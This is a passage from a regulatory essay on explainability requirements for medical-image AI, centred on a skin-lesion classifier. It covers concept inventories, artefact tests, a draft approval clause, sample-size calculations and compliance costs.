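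Unlike the provider, an assessor can ask questions that have definite answers. People may disagree about how much relevance the "ruler" unit deserves, but an assessor can add a ruler to the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the provider also has to choose its method before seeing the results, it has much less room to pick a convenient explanation.

Bordt and colleagues could reply that an assessor who can test the model directly no longer needs the explanation. This is correct for artefacts that everyone already knows about, but the explanation is useful for finding others, because she can't paste in every object that might appear beside a mole. She should treat it as a source of suspicions to test, and give the provider no credit for an inventory that merely looks reassuring.

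Legal scholars worry instead that disclosure can satisfy the law without helping anyone challenge a decision. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation may give people only the appearance of a remedy because most lack the time and expertise to use one. Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes how companies' policies, assessments and other paperwork can come to count as compliance even when they do little to protect people.

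Inspections suggest that device makers' paperwork is often poor. According to *Radiology AI Faces EU AI Act Compliance Hurdles*, the Dutch health inspectorate visited 13 companies in 2023 and 2024, and nearly half had no plan for monitoring their products after sale. The Swiss regulator found inadequate monitoring documents at 19 of 27 manufacturers. Both regulators focused on the lowest-risk class of devices, most of which reach the market without a notified body's approval, so the results may be worse than they would be for a skin classifier. They still show that required documents can be poor when nobody checks them before sale.

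The best reply to Edwards and Veale is that a refused applicant needs reasons specific enough to dispute, such as a missed payment, and shouldn't have to audit the model herself. An assessor can check on behalf of all applicants whether such reasons are true. This answers Waldman's point only if the assessor does more than collect documents and can refuse approval when a test fails. Notified bodies have that power, but providers pay them and can choose among them. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this relationship. Occasional repeat tests by a public authority would give notified bodies a reason to be strict.

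### Checks that expose a misleading inventory

An inventory can mislead through dishonesty or carelessness. The assessor usually can't tell which, but the same checks work for both.

An assessor can't tell from the number of labels whether a provider has labelled the reassuring units and left the awkward ones blank. She should rank all 512 units by relevance and see which ones lack labels. Suppose the provider has labelled 400 units, or 78%, but they receive only 45% of the relevance. The 112 unlabelled units then matter more than all the labelled ones together. She can show example images for the most relevant unlabelled units to a dermatologist who hasn't seen the provider's labels. She can also switch off all 112 at once. If many diagnoses change, the provider has left an important part of the model unexplained.

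A probe dataset that hides the problem is easier to detect. The assessor can ask how the provider selected the images and count the artefacts in them. If 8% of the training photographs show a ruler and none of the probe images do, the provider needs to explain the difference. A notified body can make this comparison early because it can see the training data long before it can access the model. If it has access to the weights, it can also run photographs from other clinics through the network, which might show that a unit labelled "dark pigment" responds even more strongly to pen marks.

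An omitted spurious concept is the hardest fault to find, since the file may contain no sign of it. The assessor should keep her own list of artefacts, paste each one onto clean photographs and compare the results with the inventory. If adding a plaster changes 12% of the diagnoses but the inventory doesn't mention plasters, she has found an omission using queries alone. She should keep part of the list secret and change it from time to time, or providers may train their networks to ignore just those artefacts. A clean result covers only the artefacts she tried. To learn whether the provider's method would find others, she can ask for the planted-concept test from the section on testing, with an artefact she chooses.

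The provider's records may also help. A notified body can visit the premises where the provider develops and tests the system, and the provider must share all necessary information. The assessor could ask for a dated log of every inventory the provider made. If a "plaster" unit appears in the March version but not in the one filed in May, she can ask why. If retraining removed the unit, the plaster test should now show no effect.

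## Writing a requirement that can be met and checked

An assessor who finds an undisclosed "plaster" unit can refuse approval only if the requirement gives her grounds to. Under a rule such as "The provider shall explain the model's reasoning," a provider could file a heat map, a diagram of the network's layers or two paragraphs of prose, and the assessor could not show that any of them falls short.

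*From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guideline on writing explainability requirements for software, calls a requirement verifiable if objective criteria or tests can determine whether a system satisfies it. It recommends counts, percentages and times, and advises against words such as "appropriate" and "intuitive". The rule above contains nothing an assessor could count or time.

Changing "explain" to "fully explain" would make the rule worse. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that a demand for "full explainability" can't be enforced unless it states an acceptable level of error, because an explanation with no error would have to be as complex as the model. A regulator therefore has to decide how much error an explanation may have.

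### What existing texts measure

US certification rules for health record software contain a checkable list. Under *Decision support interventions*, guidance from the federal health IT office (ONC), a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified product must also supply the tool's "source attributes". *ONC HTI-1*, a guide to the rule, gives their number as 31. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, they include the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data.

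The list applies widely, since National Law Review reports that more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software. But a developer could probably complete it without learning that its network responds to rulers. The list may also change soon, because ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marks this part of the rules for revision.

The engineering association IEEE tried to make transparency measurable. *IEEE P7001* (2021) describes a draft standard with levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At each level, the assessor decides whether the system has a stated property. The published version, IEEE (2021), is meant to provide "measurable, testable levels of transparency", but level 1 is easy to reach. In the draft's example for robots, a user manual is enough to reach it for users, and a system complies if it reaches level 1 for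 just one group. The drafters warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading.

Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, goes further into the model's internals. Its concept paper on machine learning sets nine objectives for explaining a system to engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and separate objectives for explaining it to end users. A company seeking approval should identify who needs explanations during the system's life and what they need, and document the methods that will provide it. The explanations should help detect remaining bias and unintended behaviour. For convolutional networks, EASA's suggested methods include finding the inputs that activate a unit most, which is also how an analyst starts a concept inventory. But EASA sets no minimum score for these methods, so a company could meet the objective with one that works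 badly.

EASA has since proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), neither this proposal nor ED-324, an aviation AI standard due in December 2026, sets a criterion for when the documents governing an AI system are structurally complete.

None of these texts states how much of a model an explanation must cover or how accurate it must be. The closest is the requirement that US lenders disclose four or five key factors with a credit score, but that number limits the explanation's length. Aviation engineers traditionally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but *Fifty Years* notes that this is difficult in a neural network because the link is "statistical rather than deterministic". A regulator can still test a statistical link by setting a limit and checking a sample against it.

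### Choices to make before drafting

The drafter should first identify the decision that the evidence will inform. For the skin classifier, this could be the notified body's decision on whether to approve it. In that case, the clause should require evidence that an assessor can test over several days. If the regulator also wants an explanation for dermatologists or patients, it should write a separate requirement with its own test.

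A requirement also has to account for the range of models it covers. *The Limits of AI Explainability* warns that a uniform standard will be infeasible for some kinds of model, and Dreyer and colleagues found that even image networks differed greatly in how clear their units' concepts were. Their clarity scores agreed fairly well with the judgements of more than 200 people (correlations above 0.74). Vision transformers and small, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored worse. A coverage figure that is achievable for one network may be unachievable for another, and a full inventory isn't feasible for a large language model.

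Requiring providers to label every unit would be a mistake. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), a study of vision transformers, analyses only neurons that score above a threshold, since some neurons may have no clear label. A provider who had to label the rest would be tempted to invent labels for them.

A requirement also needs a test, someone to verify it and consequences for failure. The consequences should depend on what went wrong. A network with many unlabelled units is hard to understand but may be safe, while one that misses melanomas when there is a plaster next to them is dangerous even if every unit has a label.

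### A draft clause

The clause below applies these choices to the skin classifier. All its figures are illustrative.

1. This clause applies to neural networks that sort medical images into a fixed set of diagnoses. The provider files the evidence with its application for approval.
2. For each diagnosis, the provider ranks the units in a named layer by relevance and lists them until the list holds 80% of the total. Each listed unit has a tested label or the word "unlabelled". The provider reports the share of relevance on unlabelled units.
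3. A label passes if at least 70% of the new photographs that strongly activate the unit show the concept.
4. The provider adds each spurious concept on its list, and each artefact on the regulator's list, to clean photographs. No artefact may change more than 2% of diagnoses, counted separately for melanomas and other lesions.
5. The provider chooses the layer, method and settings before seeing the results, and repeats the tests after every update to the network.
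6. The assessor chooses the photographs, reruns a random sample of relevance maps and adds artefacts of her own.
7. If an artefact exceeds the 2% limit, the assessor refuses approval until the provider retrains the network or restricts its use. If a label fails, the provider changes it to "unlabelled". If unlabelled units hold more than 30% of the relevance, two dermatologists examine their example images, and the provider tests any artefact they recognise.

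Any provider with access to its own network can produce the list in point 2, because "unlabelled" is a permitted entry. If the 80% were instead a pass mark for labelled concepts, a provider could reach it with vague labels such as "skin texture". Only the artefact test can block approval, and it doesn't depend on the choice of explanation method.

### Where the numbers could come from

The 80% threshold should be high enough for the list to include the concepts that matter. A regulator could test this by training several networks with planted artefacts that affect the diagnosis to different degrees, then checking how far down each ranking the responsible units appear. The threshold is adequate if every artefact that changes more than 2% of diagnoses appears within the first 80% of relevance. If some appear only at 95%, the list has to be longer.

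For labels, the choice of measure matters as much as the pass mark. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, simulate a concept that appears in one image in 1,000. The unit and the label agree on 95% of images, mostly because the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. But fewer than 2% of the images that activate the unit show the concept. A clause demanding "95% accuracy" would accept this label, while the draft clause would reject it because point 3 counts only photographs that activate the unit.

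Yan and colleagues also derive error limits that show how many photographs a test needs. If the provider wants the measured percentage to be within a margin ε of the true one, with a chance δ of being wrong, and picks the label from c candidates using the same photographs, it needs

n ≥ log(2c/δ) / (2ε²)

photographs that activate the unit. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, a label chosen beforehand needs 185 photographs (c = 1). A label picked from 1,000 candidates needs 530, so testing on new photographs saves a good deal of work.

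If a unit counts as strongly active in 5% of photographs, the 2,533 test photographs that Dreyer and colleagues used would provide about 127 for each unit, which gives a margin of error of 12 points. A provider with that test set would need a measured result of about 82% to conclude that a label passes the 70% mark. Yan and colleagues also offer a method that produces a set of possible labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. A set such as "ruler or other straight edge" is less specific than "ruler", but the assessor can rely on it more.

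The 2% limit should reflect the harm that a changed diagnosis can do. If 5% of 100,000 photographs show a melanoma, 1% show a plaster, and the two are unrelated, 50 photographs show both. If plasters hide 2% of the melanomas that the classifier would otherwise detect in those photographs, it misses at most one extra cancer. An artefact with the same effect that appears in 30% of photographs would hide up to 30. A regulator would therefore do better to set a stricter limit for common artefacts than to apply a single limit to all of them.

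A stricter limit also needs a larger sample. The calculation that gave 59 cases for a 5% limit gives 149 for a 2% limit and 598 for a 0.5% limit. These figures assume 95% confidence and no changed diagnosis for any photograph in the sample.

### What the work would cost

Computing the labels is a small part of the work. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a method that labelled all the units in five layers of a common image network in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one graphics processor, while an older method took more than four hours. Repeating that run 100 times to test the labels' stability would take the provider less than seven hours.

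People's time costs much more, and good published figures are lacking. The estimate below assumes that 150 of the classifier's 512 units hold 80% of the relevance. Two dermatologists each check 185 photographs per unit, spending five seconds on each photograph. The provider tests the six kinds of artefact that Dreyer and colleagues listed (hairs, plasters, reddened skin, rulers, dark image corners and skin markings). It tests each kind on 149 photographs for each of the two diagnoses, which makes 1,788 edited photographs.

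| Task | Hours for the first filing | Hours after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the software and write the concept lists | 96 | 8 |
| Check the labels | 77 | 77 |
| Make and check the edited photographs | 55 | 0 |
| Run the artefact tests, ablations and random controls | 16 | 8 |
| Write the report | 40 | 16 |
| Total | 284 | 109 |

At an assumed €100 an hour, the first filing would cost about €28,000 and each update about €11,000. These estimates exclude retraining a network that fails, and the true cost could easily be half or double. Most of the cost of an update comes from the label checks, which have to be repeated because retraining can change what each unit responds to. A provider who retrains every month would pay about €130,000 a year for repeat tests, which is a good reason to update less often or to limit the full label check to major changes.

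### When another approach works better

A regulator could require a readable model instead. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model is readable. Someone must divide the model into parts and state what each part does, with evidence such as a mathematical derivation or an ablation. They must also explain how the parts combine. For example, if one part calculates the risk from age and another the risk from blood pressure, they must say whether the model adds or multiplies the two. The model passes only if these statements cover all of it.

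Merry and colleagues report that PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that doctors in New Zealand use, passes. They also argue that a very large regression model might fail and a sparse neural network might pass, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a model is readable because of its type.

This requirement works better than a concept inventory when the inputs already have names, as they do for PREDICT and the bank's credit model, because the assessor gets an account of the whole calculation with no part left unlabelled. It helps less with the skin classifier, where even a concept bottleneck version would probably fail the requirement because of the part that turns pixels into concept scores. Merry and colleagues point out that a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world, so even a readable model needs a check for spurious concepts.

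The second alternative is to test for known artefacts and require no explanation. For the skin classifier, this would take the 55 hours for edited photographs and perhaps 20 more to run the tests and report the results, about a quarter of the work. The assessor only needs to submit photographs and receive diagnoses, and the same test works on any kind of network. It also measures the danger more directly. In the audit by Dreyer and colleagues, tests with added artefacts showed that switching off 40 suspicious units had barely helped.

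Behavioural tests are better when specialists already know the likely artefacts, when the assessor can't get the weights, or when the network is too hard to label. But they miss any artefact that nobody thought to test for. An inventory is therefore worth the extra work mainly for new uses and new kinds of data, where no reliable list of artefacts exists yet.

Restrictions on use can work even if nobody understands the model. EASA expects an aviation system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which the company guarantees its performance. The skin classifier could similarly check for plasters and prompt staff to retake the photograph without them. Suppose plasters cause the classifier to miss 12% of melanomas, far above the draft limit of 2%. It would then miss six of the 50 melanomas photographed with a plaster in the earlier example. If the check catches 95% of plasters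 and staff remove them, the expected number of misses drops to 0.3, compared with one for a network that just meets the limit.

A restriction works better than an inventory when the provider knows the problem, software can recognise it reliably, and staff can easily correct it, for example by removing a plaster. But a clinic can't turn away every patient with reddened skin, and a restriction doesn't protect against an artefact that nobody has found.

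### Small firms, trade secrets and immature methods

The cost of complying with the draft clause hardly depends on how many customers a provider has. A company that sells the classifier to ten clinics would pay about €2,800 per clinic for the first filing, and one with 1,000 clinics about €28. Regulators could reduce this difference by publishing a shared set of edited photographs, while keeping some back for their own checks. They could also let small firms start with behavioural tests and ask for an inventory only if the results are poor or the use is new. Exempting small firms from the artefact limit would be much harder to defend, because a missed melanoma harms the patient just as much when the company is small.

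Providers may also object that an inventory reveals trade secrets. It discloses less than the weights do, but a competitor could still learn which signs of disease the network uses. *IEEE P7001* addresses this by giving different groups different information. At the higher levels, safety certifiers may see source code, details of the training data and whatever they need to repeat the provider's tests, while bystanders receive far less. For the skin classifier, the assessor could receive the full inventory, and hospitals could receive only the artefacts that still affect diagnoses. A provider shouldn't be able to withhold those, since hospitals need them to use the product safely.

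*IEEE P7001* also acknowledges that secrecy is often a first line of defence for security. This matters more to the bank, because an applicant who knew every concept in its credit model could tailor her application to them. That is a fair reason to withhold the full inventory from the public, but not from a supervisor.

The objection that methods are immature is the hardest to answer. If a law had named the best heat-map method of 2017, providers might still be filing those maps today. The IEEE standard acknowledges the same problem, stating that the field was too young to judge what would be practical during the standard's lifetime. It based its lowest level on what well-designed systems already offered, and let some higher levels depend on techniques still in development. EASA expects its list of methods to change as research progresses.

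*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues that regulators need standard measures of explanation quality that resist manipulation. Until regulators set them, each provider can choose a measure that suits its product. A regulator could set the artefact test now, since it will remain valid whichever explanation method providers use. It could require providers to report coverage and label accuracy for a few years, then set binding limits once it has results from many networks. The law would then contain only the duty and the consequences of failure, with the tests in a standard that has a fixed review date.

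In Europe, that standard is still open to influence. An earlier draft, listed by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The part that reached public enquiry in May 2026 covers only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page. Transparency and human oversight now have their own draft, prEN 18229-3, which ISS (2026) registered as a new project in March. According to the European Commission, the standard will come with an annex matching its clauses to the AI Act's requirements if the EU's Official Journal eventually lists it. A provider could then look up which test corresponds to the duty to let deployers "interpret a system's output".
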